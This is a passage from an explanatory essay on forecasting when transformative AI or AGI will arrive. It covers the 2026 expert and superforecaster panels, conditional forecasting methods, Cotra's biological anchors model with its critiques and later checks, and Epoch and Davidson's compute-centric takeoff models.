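In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists.

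The institute asked for the probability of this happening before 2100 and, assuming that it does, for the year. The median expert said 80 per cent and 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. These dates leave out every future in which AGI takes longer than this century. To put those futures back, we can multiply each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8:

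| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. So the assumption moves the median about seven years earlier, from roughly 2057 to 2050. This is approximate, because it combines medians from people who may have disagreed on both questions. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is 40 per cent.

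A conditional median can also become earlier when a forecaster becomes more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40 per cent chance before 2050, 40 per cent between 2050 and 2100, and 20 per cent later or never. The median, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, is 2050. If the forecaster then moves 20 points from the second half of the century to "later or never", 40 of the remaining 60 points fall before 2050. The conditional median becomes earlier, even though AGI is no more likely before 2050 than it was. Anyone comparing these medians from year to year should also check the probability of AGI by 2100, which falls from 80 to 60 per cent in this example.

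### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Panelists in the same survey also forecast the longest task time horizon, at 80 per cent success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

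Todd, a panel member since August 2025, collected cases like this in October 2026. The table combines his figures with the panel's published medians.

| Measure | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
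| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On FrontierMath, AI passed the figure that the median expert had forecast for 2030 about four years early. Researchers outside the panel were even further off about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

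Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, unlike experts, superforecasters and the public, had been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Todd attributes his own early errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged benchmark scores, where going from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

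Todd compared central forecasts with outcomes. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the outcome fell inside the range he had given. Three outcomes did, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. He didn't calculate Brier scores. The two misses are weaker evidence of a consistent bias than two unrelated errors would be, because a general improvement in AI raises scores in both mathematics and programming.

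The panelists' error on work hours may come partly from their starting figure. They had been told that AI assisted about 2 per cent of work hours in late 2024, but the researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1 per cent. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### Conditional trees and conditional pairs

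Forecasters can use a conditional tree to work out beforehand how far earlier events should move a date in the 2050s. Finding that their short-term forecasts were too slow isn't enough to work this out. The tree starts from a distant question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2050, and adds earlier events that ought to change the answer. The forecaster gives the probability of each event, and the probability of AGI with and without it.

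Some events are much more informative than others. If an event has probability *p*, and AGI has probability *a* with the event and *b* without it, the forecaster's overall probability is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. When the event happens or fails to happen, this will change on average by

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × |*a* − *b*|

Bob, who earlier gave continued hardware growth a 30 per cent chance, can expect news about chips to move his AI forecast by 13 points. Jane, who gave it 90 per cent, can expect hers to move by only 5. An event is of little use to a forecaster if it almost certainly won't happen or would hardly change the forecast.

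The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, given several hypothetical developments.

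Metaculus publishes the simplest kind of tree, a conditional pair, which has one event and two branches. Forecasters answer "If A happens, will B happen?" and "If A doesn't happen, will B happen?" Once A is settled, the site voids the branch that didn't come true and scores the other. A conditional prediction market does the same with money, returning all stakes on the void branch. In the example at the start of this section, A would be chip growth of no more than 20 per cent a year and B would be reaching the 160-hour task time horizon.

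If the pair showed 18 per cent with slow chips and 52 per cent with fast ones, it would be tempting to conclude that slowing chips would cut the chance of the milestone by 34 points. But a chip slowdown can be a sign that investors have lost interest, as in the earlier discussion of conditional forecasts. Suppose the chance of the milestone depends on both:

| | Chips improve fast | Chips improve slowly |
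|---|---|---|
| Investors stay keen on AI | 60% | 50% |
| Investors lose interest | 20% | 10% |

Whatever investors do, slow chips lower the chance by 10 points. Now suppose investors are equally likely to stay keen or lose interest, and chips improve slowly in 20 per cent of the futures where they stay keen and 80 per cent of those where they don't. The averages then come out at

- slow chips: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 per cent
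- fast chips: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 per cent

Both forecasts in the pair are correct, and a trader who knew all this would still pay those prices. But if a government slowed chip progress without affecting investors, the chance would fall from 40 to 30 per cent, less than a third of the difference between the two forecasts. AI could also affect chip progress, if capable systems help engineers design better chips.

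The survey by Karger and colleagues has a real example of the same gap. Experts expect that, if AI progress is rapid, the share of American adults who work or look for work will fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. But Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of that seven-point fall to AI.

Naming a cause in the condition, such as a tax on new chip factories, may not be enough to isolate its effect. Governments might impose the tax because AI was advancing alarmingly fast, so comparing forecasts with and without the tax could suggest that taxing chips speeds AI up. Forecasters can instead be asked directly how much a tax would delay AI, but nobody could score their answers, because we will see what happens with the tax or without it, not both.

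### When the rule and the ability come apart

An exact rule usually replaces the ability people care about with something easier to check. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that METR can score. A model could reach 160 hours on them and still be poor at a month of ordinary programming, where much of the work is finding out what the customer wants. The forecast at the start of this section would then count as correct even though the original claim was false.

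In the 2022 tournament, AGI would count as having arrived once the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance by 2030, 20.5 per cent by 2050 and 74.8 per cent by 2100, according to an analysis that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Those figures combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about Bostrom, who might announce AGI early, late or never. LEAP's majority vote depends less on one person's judgement, but panelists may still become harder to impress as they get used to AI.

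Forecasters can't easily know in advance how closely a stand-in will track the outcome it replaces. Todd had expected a large gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and producing new mathematics. Partly for that reason, he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. That gap turned out to be small, but the gap between benchmark scores and economic growth has so far been large.

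A rule can also miss an ability that AI has. Formal validation of the Millennium Prize solution could take several years, so a question that required it might resolve as though AI had not solved such a problem by 2027, even if AI had. LEAP's definition of AGI would exclude a system that met every performance standard but cost six times as much as the people it replaced.

Broad scenarios avoid some of this narrowness, but parts of a scenario may come true without the others. In LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so that part is already out of date, regardless of what household robots can do by 2030. The panel will have to decide how much weight to give each part when it votes.

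The institute says it will never score the answers to one question because they are subjective. The question asks how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the Industrial Revolution at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so their opinions did change, but nobody will be able to say whether the new answers were better.

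## Biological anchors: a forecast built on hardware prices, 2020

The 2022 tournament also collected forecasts of chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic progress. These are the three growth inputs to the model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, summarised the report on his blog Cold Takes, where he took the milestone to be AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

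Like Moravec, Cotra began with the computing power of the brain, but she asked how much computing it takes to train a humanlike mind rather than to run one, as Moravec had.

### Six guesses at the compute requirement

Cotra's starting figure for the brain was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains, she then allowed AI ten times as much, or 10¹⁶, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than nature's. A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that, but it could not have trained such an AI in a reasonable time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the sort of machine that runs it would take tens or hundreds of years.

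Nobody knew how much training a brain-sized model would need, so Cotra made six comparisons, which she called anchors. She gave each a probability distribution over the training compute required with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight | Median requirement, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a person's brain while growing up | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ |
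| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome holds | 10% | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 15% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second over a billion seconds (about 32 years). Cotra raised this figure substantially to allow for machines learning less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor mostly counts computation in nematode worms, which are so numerous that all other animals add a negligible amount to the total.

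"Horizon" here means how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It describes training, so it is different from METR's task time horizon. A language model learns from each word as soon as it has guessed it. A model that learned only from the results of day-long projects would use a day of computing for each lesson:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

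Lessons that last a thousand times longer therefore require a thousand times more computation. This is the main reason the median requirement rises about 3,000-fold from the short horizon to the medium, and again from the medium to the long.

The weights on the six anchors add up to 90 per cent. Epoch AI explains the remaining 10 per cent as the chance that all six are far too low. Matthew Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, noted that the combined distribution gives appreciable probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Cotra moved some probability away from the low end because developers had already trained models with amounts of compute near the bottom of the lifetime anchor's range, and those models had not been transformative.

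### What a developer can afford

The other half of the model estimates how much effective compute the best-funded developer could buy for one training run in each future year. It multiplies FLOP per dollar, spending on the run and the algorithmic gain since 2020, which all grow exponentially at first and then level off. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) goes through Cotra's reasons for the hardware part. She expected a dollar to buy twice as much computing every 2.5 years, starting from about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, until the total gain reached a millionfold. That is half as many orders of magnitude as computers had gained in the previous sixty years. To check that such growth was possible, she listed where a gain over the next twenty years might come from:

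- better transistors: 3x
- chips designed for deep learning: 6x
- chipmakers recovering their research costs over more years: 2x
- buyers keeping their chips for longer: 2x
- economies of scale and further specialisation: 2x

Multiplied together, these give 144x in twenty years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. The model's rate is slightly faster and gives 256x over the same period.

For spending, Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. She worked backwards from 2040, when she thought a company might pay hundreds of billions of dollars for a whole project to build transformative AI, including perhaps $100 billion for the final run. In the model, spending doubles every 2.5 years from 2025 and eventually levels off at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a per cent of US GDP.

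Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She also capped the total gain by 2100, with limits ranging from 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year equals the share of the requirement distribution at or below the amount of computation the developer can buy. If the developer can afford the equivalent of 10³³ FLOP, for instance, every scenario that needs 10³³ or less counts towards the probability. Cotra's best guesses gave about 8 per cent by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The probability, which can't exceed 90 per cent, rises by nearly two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, then by 0.6 points a year as spending and algorithms level off.

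This is the probability that somebody could pay for the training, not that somebody will have done it. Cotra still put her median for the arrival of transformative AI at 2050. The forecast was also conditional, because she did not model outside events that might halt AI research.

### The hardware rate on its own

A simplified version of the model isolates the effect of chip prices. It uses Cotra's original inputs and the median requirement for each anchor. Each trend grows steadily until it hits its ceiling, instead of slowing gradually. The spending ceiling starts at 1 per cent of American GDP in 2020, about $210 billion, and grows by 3 per cent a year. The table gives the year in which each requirement becomes affordable when the price of computing halves every 2, 2.5 or 3.5 years.

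| Anchor | Every 2 years | Every 2.5 years (Cotra) | Every 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2036 | 2038 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2044 | 2046 |
| Medium horizon | 2042 | 2045 | 2052 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2063 | 2077 |
| Evolution | After 2100 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

The assumed rate of hardware progress hardly affects the date forecast by the lifetime anchor but moves the long-horizon anchor's date by 22 years. By the late 2040s, spending has reached its limit, as has algorithmic progress for most anchors, so further progress depends almost entirely on chips. Arguments about Moore's law therefore matter mostly to people who expect transformative AI to need a lot of compute.

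The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, and its median compute requirement becomes affordable before 2050 at Cotra's rate of hardware progress but after 2050 at the slowest rate. A modest change in the assumed rate is therefore enough to determine whether the model gives close to even odds by mid-century.

### Barnett's objection

Barnett thought the slower rate more likely. He cited an estimate that prices had halved only every 3.5 years over the previous decade. Cotra knew about the slowdown and agreed that recent data were probably more informative, but she gave three reasons for her figure. The faster trend had lasted much longer, it had survived several changes of technology, and an adviser had told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on its predecessor. Barnett found the last two reasons weak. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years,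 or more slowly as chips approached physical limits, and gave an 80 per cent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

Barnett's main complaint, however, was about uncertainty. Cotra put most of her effort into the compute requirement and gave it a distribution 26 orders of magnitude wide, but she used single numbers for her growth rates. The final probabilities therefore left out any doubt about chips, spending or algorithms. Someone who thinks the three halving times in the table are equally likely should spread the medium-horizon date over at least ten years, even if they are certain about the compute requirement. Barnett had previously thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind much.

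A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that greater uncertainty about growth makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so Barnett's argument should have raised his probability of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter also suspected that for the next few years, and maybe for ten, the price of computing would fall faster for AI than in general because of specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic.

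Another commenter, who worked in the chip industry, gave a reason to expect slower growth. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A new factory cost $17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. A third person replied that factories had become more productive as they became more expensive, so the cost of each chip had stayed fairly steady. Higher productivity explains how the trend has lasted so far, but not how anyone would pay for the factories of the 2060s.

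### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her new forecast gave it a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a level her earlier forecast had not reached until 2036, and a 60 per cent chance by 2050.

The most important reason for the ten-year shift in Cotra's median was that she had started forecasting a less demanding ability. She had been imagining AI that could do nearly everything a remote scientific worker does. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon learn to do the rest. She also thought programming and machine-learning research might need only short-horizon training, which made the anchors that required less compute more likely. Because the two medians are for different abilities, comparing them directly exaggerates how much she had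 learned about the pace of progress.

She also corrected her estimate of what computing cost in 2020. The original estimate relied on an older chip, on rental prices that big companies don't pay, and on the assumption that training runs use a third of a chip's capacity when they could use about half. These corrections raised her estimate of the computing a dollar bought by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. If computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, the same gain would take about eight years. She kept her assumed rate of hardware growth the same, so correcting the 2020 price changed her forecast more than anything she had learned about the trend.

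### The tournament's figures in Cotra's model

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced Cotra's growth inputs with the median forecasts of about 30 superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. It kept Cotra's distribution over compute requirements because nobody had asked the superforecasters about them.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
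| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Result** | | |
| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

The superforecasters' figures moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. The optimistic ends of their ranges gave a 32 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by 2050, and the pessimistic ends gave 7 per cent. Two groups could therefore accept the same theory about brains and training and still give dates about forty years apart.

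According to Hadshar, spending made the largest difference, followed by the rate at which chips get cheaper. A $35 million training run whose cost doubles every 8.4 years would cost about $300 million in 2050. Under Cotra's assumptions, the spending limit in that year is about $500 billion, some 1,700 times as much. At her rate of price improvement, chips would take 27 years to become that much cheaper. Many superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, whereas Cotra had asked how much a company would pay if it expected to build something transformative.

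Some of the other differences come from the questions the superforecasters answered. They forecast retail prices for chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. Their forecast of algorithmic progress covered only image recognition up to 2030, and Cotra expected faster progress on a narrow, well-measured task than towards transformative AI. Lowering the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress to correct for this barely changed the results.

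The superforecasters didn't accept the model's conclusion even when it used their own inputs. Those inputs implied a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent over its previous best. People who expect powerful AI but doubt that economies can grow so fast would give a low answer, and the same group did give artificial general intelligence a 13 per cent chance by 2070. Their answers were also somewhat inconsistent, since they gave growth above 15 per cent a 3 per cent chance by 2100, less than the 3.75 per cent they gave it by 2070.

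### Whether brains say anything about the date

After opening with the imaginary Moravec of 1988, Yudkowsky's essay attacked Cotra's method itself. In a passage quoted in an index entry titled *Moore's Law*, he argued that we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, so we have no reason to expect the two amounts to be close. "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock," he wrote. He compared this with energy use, where we know more about both sides and can see that brains and machines consume very different amounts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent such methods.

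New methods might equally need more computing than the anchors suggest. The entry on *Bio Anchors* in the same index calls this a strong reply, since earlier forecasters such as Moravec had expected AI too soon. (Moravec's dates were later than his critics supposed, as the section on his forecasts explains.) Yudkowsky answered that new paradigms would on balance make AI arrive sooner, and that Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training.

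In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He treated the anchors as a way to set an upper bound on when AI might arrive. The expensive anchors assume that developers make up for poor methods with enormous amounts of computing. If that much computing becomes affordable this century, AI is likely to arrive by then, and better methods would bring it sooner.

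This reply gives up the claim that brains determine the date, which was Yudkowsky's target, and keeps a weaker one that still depends heavily on how fast hardware prices fall. Barnett pointed out that Cotra's model reaches large amounts of compute by 2100 mainly because it assumes rapid price falls for fifty years, and that under her more conservative assumptions developers do not come close to the evolution anchor. In the simplified version above, the long-horizon anchor becomes affordable this century even if prices halve only every 3.5 years. Karnofsky's bound therefore holds at Barnett's hardware rate if AI needs no more compute than the long-horizon anchor, but fails if AI needs as much as evolution did.

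By 2026 no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had arrived, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Much of the improvement since 2020 had come from more computing, as Cotra assumed. However, Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s because either deep learning would produce results quickly or researchers would find something better. The first of these predictions has held up well. The strange anchors also mattered less than critics thought, because the lowest and highest roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. Nobody can check whether the anchors are in the right place until somebody has built transformative AI and can measure the compute it requires.

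### The growth inputs by 2026

The growth inputs can be checked against real data much sooner than the requirement can. Cotra's hardware rate means 32 per cent more computing per dollar each year. Epoch AI estimated 49 per cent for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, and its older estimate for hardware in general was about 30 per cent. Barnett's doubling time of three to four years means 19 to 26 per cent a year, which so far looks too slow for AI chips, as the commenter had suspected. But his forecast covered fifty years, and until mid-2024 prices were improving more slowly than he expected.

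Cotra's spending forecast was bold and roughly right about growth. In 2020 the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, a game-playing system, and cost about $1 million. Cotra forecast $1 billion by 2025, which meant growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The superforecasters did much worse. They forecast $35 million for 2024, but developers had already spent more than that on a single run by 2023.

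Cotra was badly wrong about algorithms, the part of the model she had warned readers she'd spent the least time on. Her main evidence was a 2020 study of image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of 24 to 42 months because she expected slower progress on a broad ability that researchers couldn't measure directly.

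Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later found, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Every halving time Cotra used is longer than 22 months. Astral Codex Ten attributes the mistake to the choice of task. It argues that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and the obvious savings had already been made, while methods at the frontier could still improve a lot. If so, Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction.

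The next table applies each correction separately to the simplified model and gives the year when the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Price-performance grows 49% a year | 2041 |
| Spending grows 3.5x a year from 2025, up to the same ceiling | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, up to the same ceiling | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, with no ceiling | 2033 |

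Cotra capped algorithmic gains for this anchor at a thousandfold by 2100, and with that ceiling in place, faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the forecast. Algorithms reach the ceiling around 2040 at her rate and in 2026 at 3x a year, but in both cases the developer must wait until 2045 for sufficient chips and money. Also removing the ceiling brings the date forward by twelve years, three times as much as correcting the hardware rate. Faster growth in spending has little effect because spending soon reaches a ceiling too. No similar limit applies to the delay from much slower spending growth, which is why the superforecasters' budgets delayed the forecast so much.

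Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x. Algorithms improved roughly 3x a year instead of the assumed 1.3x, which accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest may come from longer training runs, which Cotra left out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Developers are unlikely to let a run go on for much more than a year, so this source of growth will end. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, it gave 2030.

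Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic suggests that the error on algorithms may be even larger. Under Cotra's revised figures, a $1 billion training run in 2025 could use 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a thirtieth of that, and AI still progressed faster than the model implied.

Barnett's criticism of relying on single numbers has therefore held up better than his chip forecast. Cotra tried other values in a sensitivity analysis, but her main result still gave less than a 10 per cent chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, made the same criticism as Barnett and also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about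 2030, about twenty years earlier than hers.

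## Models in which AI progress changes the hardware rate

Barnett criticized Cotra's model for using single numbers for growth in chips, spending and algorithms. In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a model that gave each of them a range. Users could set investment, price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement separately. A Monte Carlo simulation then calculated the probability that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by each year.

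### Changing only the hardware setting

The Direct Approach bases its compute requirement on text prediction instead of brains. Language models predict text better when developers train them with more compute, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. As the predictions improve, a judge has to read more of a model's writing to tell it from a human expert's. Epoch AI estimated how much training compute a model would need to pass for an expert over roughly the length of a scientific paper, and assumed that such a model could automate research. Since developers might find a way to automate research with less compute, Epoch AI treated the result as an upper limit and scaled the requirements down, for example from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

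With the default settings, transformative AI had a 57 per cent chance of being affordable by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100. The median year was 2029.

A simplified version of the model isolates the effect of the hardware setting. It starts in 2023 with a $61 million training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and uses the middle of each default range. Spending grows 2.96x a year until it reaches 0.14 per cent of world output, and algorithms improve 1.84x a year up to a total gain of about 160,000-fold. The table shows the year each requirement becomes affordable.

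| Compute requirement, FLOP | Price-performance grows 1.4x a year | 1.2x a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2029 | 2029 | 6 months |
| 10³³ | 2032 | 2034 | 1.9 years |
| 10³⁵ | 2037 | 2040 | 2.8 years |
| 10³⁷ | 2042 | 2056 | 14 years |

The slower rate barely moves the date in the top row, which matches the model's median. As in Cotra's model, it matters much more once the other inputs reach their ceilings (spending in 2030 and algorithms in 2042). These delays are somewhat too long, because the full model assumes that buyers replace chips less often when chips improve slowly. Buyers keep chips for 2.4 years if speeds rise by 40 per cent a year and for 4 years if speeds rise by 20 per cent. Keeping a chip longer gets more computing out of each dollar spent on it.

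Other choices change the date in the top row by more. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth from 34–91 per cent a year to 146–246 per cent. Using the middle of the old range delays the date by 2.7 years. Removing the downward adjustment to the compute requirement delays it by 4.5 years.

### Where a hardware rate comes from

The forecasts above assume that AI progress doesn't affect the pace of chip progress. But chip companies fund their research largely from chip sales. If AI becomes more useful, customers buy more chips, investors put more money into better ones, and engineers may use AI to design them.

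*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calculates the hardware rate from research spending. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings of price-performance. Returns diminish because each further doubling of price-performance requires cumulative spending to rise by about 15 per cent, which is a larger amount each time. Chips therefore keep improving at the same rate only if annual spending keeps growing.

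Cumulative spending had recently been growing by about 5 per cent a year, which implies that price-performance grows 1.28x a year. The next table shows the effect of different paths for annual research spending from that starting point.

| Annual research spending | Growth in price-performance after ten years | Total gain over the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1.18x a year | 7.6x |
| Grows 5% a year | 1.28x a year | 12x |
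| Grows 17% a year | 1.81x a year | 67x |

The 17 per cent is Davidson's guess at how fast spending would grow once investors "wake up" to AI's potential. The returns to research are the same in all three rows. A forecaster who assumes chips will improve 1.2x a year is therefore also forecasting research budgets, usually without saying so.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built this relationship into a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. It divides human work into cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI can do more of them as the largest training run grows. The milestone is AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that can do practically all of these tasks as well as a professional. His best guess is that training this AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For the simulations, he drew on Cotra's distribution of compute requirements.

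AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks needs 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. The evidence for this gap is weak, and Davidson considered anything from tenfold to 100-millionfold plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, a factor of about 100,000. Comparing people's brain sizes and IQ scores suggests a factor of only about 100.

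At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of tasks that AI can do. It then adds AI's work to the human effort going into chips, algorithms and the rest of the economy, and updates price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and budgets for the next step.

If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. As long as AI at least keeps up with them, total output rises by a factor of

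1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

AI can do far more than keep up, because developers can run many copies. But the tasks that still need people hold everything back, and with Davidson's best guess for how much, even unlimited copies would raise output by no more than

1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³

Automating half of the tasks in chip research would therefore speed it up twofold to eightfold, and automating a fifth would speed it up 1.25-fold to twofold. These factors multiply any increase in human effort, so doubling both the human and the AI contribution quadruples research. Research also needs equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers without additional equipment would speed up hardware progress about 100-fold.

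With his best-guess settings, going from AI that can automate 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help and about five if it does. The median across 10,000 random draws was about three years. The next table shows how fast price-performance was growing before AI could automate every task, using the median doubling times from those draws.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
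|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 1.25x |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 1.29x |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.8x |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 10x |

No single rate fits this path. A constant rate of 1.4x would be a little too high for most of the decade and far too low at the end. The last row is the hardest to believe, because the model leaves out delays in putting new AI to work, and a chip factory takes around two years to build.

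With this feedback, if the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20 and 100 per cent automation makes AGI arrive sooner. AI becomes useful at a lower level of compute and has longer to speed up the remaining research.

### GATE and the choice of how much to spend

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand and called his assumptions about it "hacky". *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, calculates investment instead. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, hardware research, algorithm research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over the long run. AI that can do more tasks makes the economy richer, and the planner can invest some of the gains in more AI.

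*GATE* also sets physical limits. Its equation for hardware is

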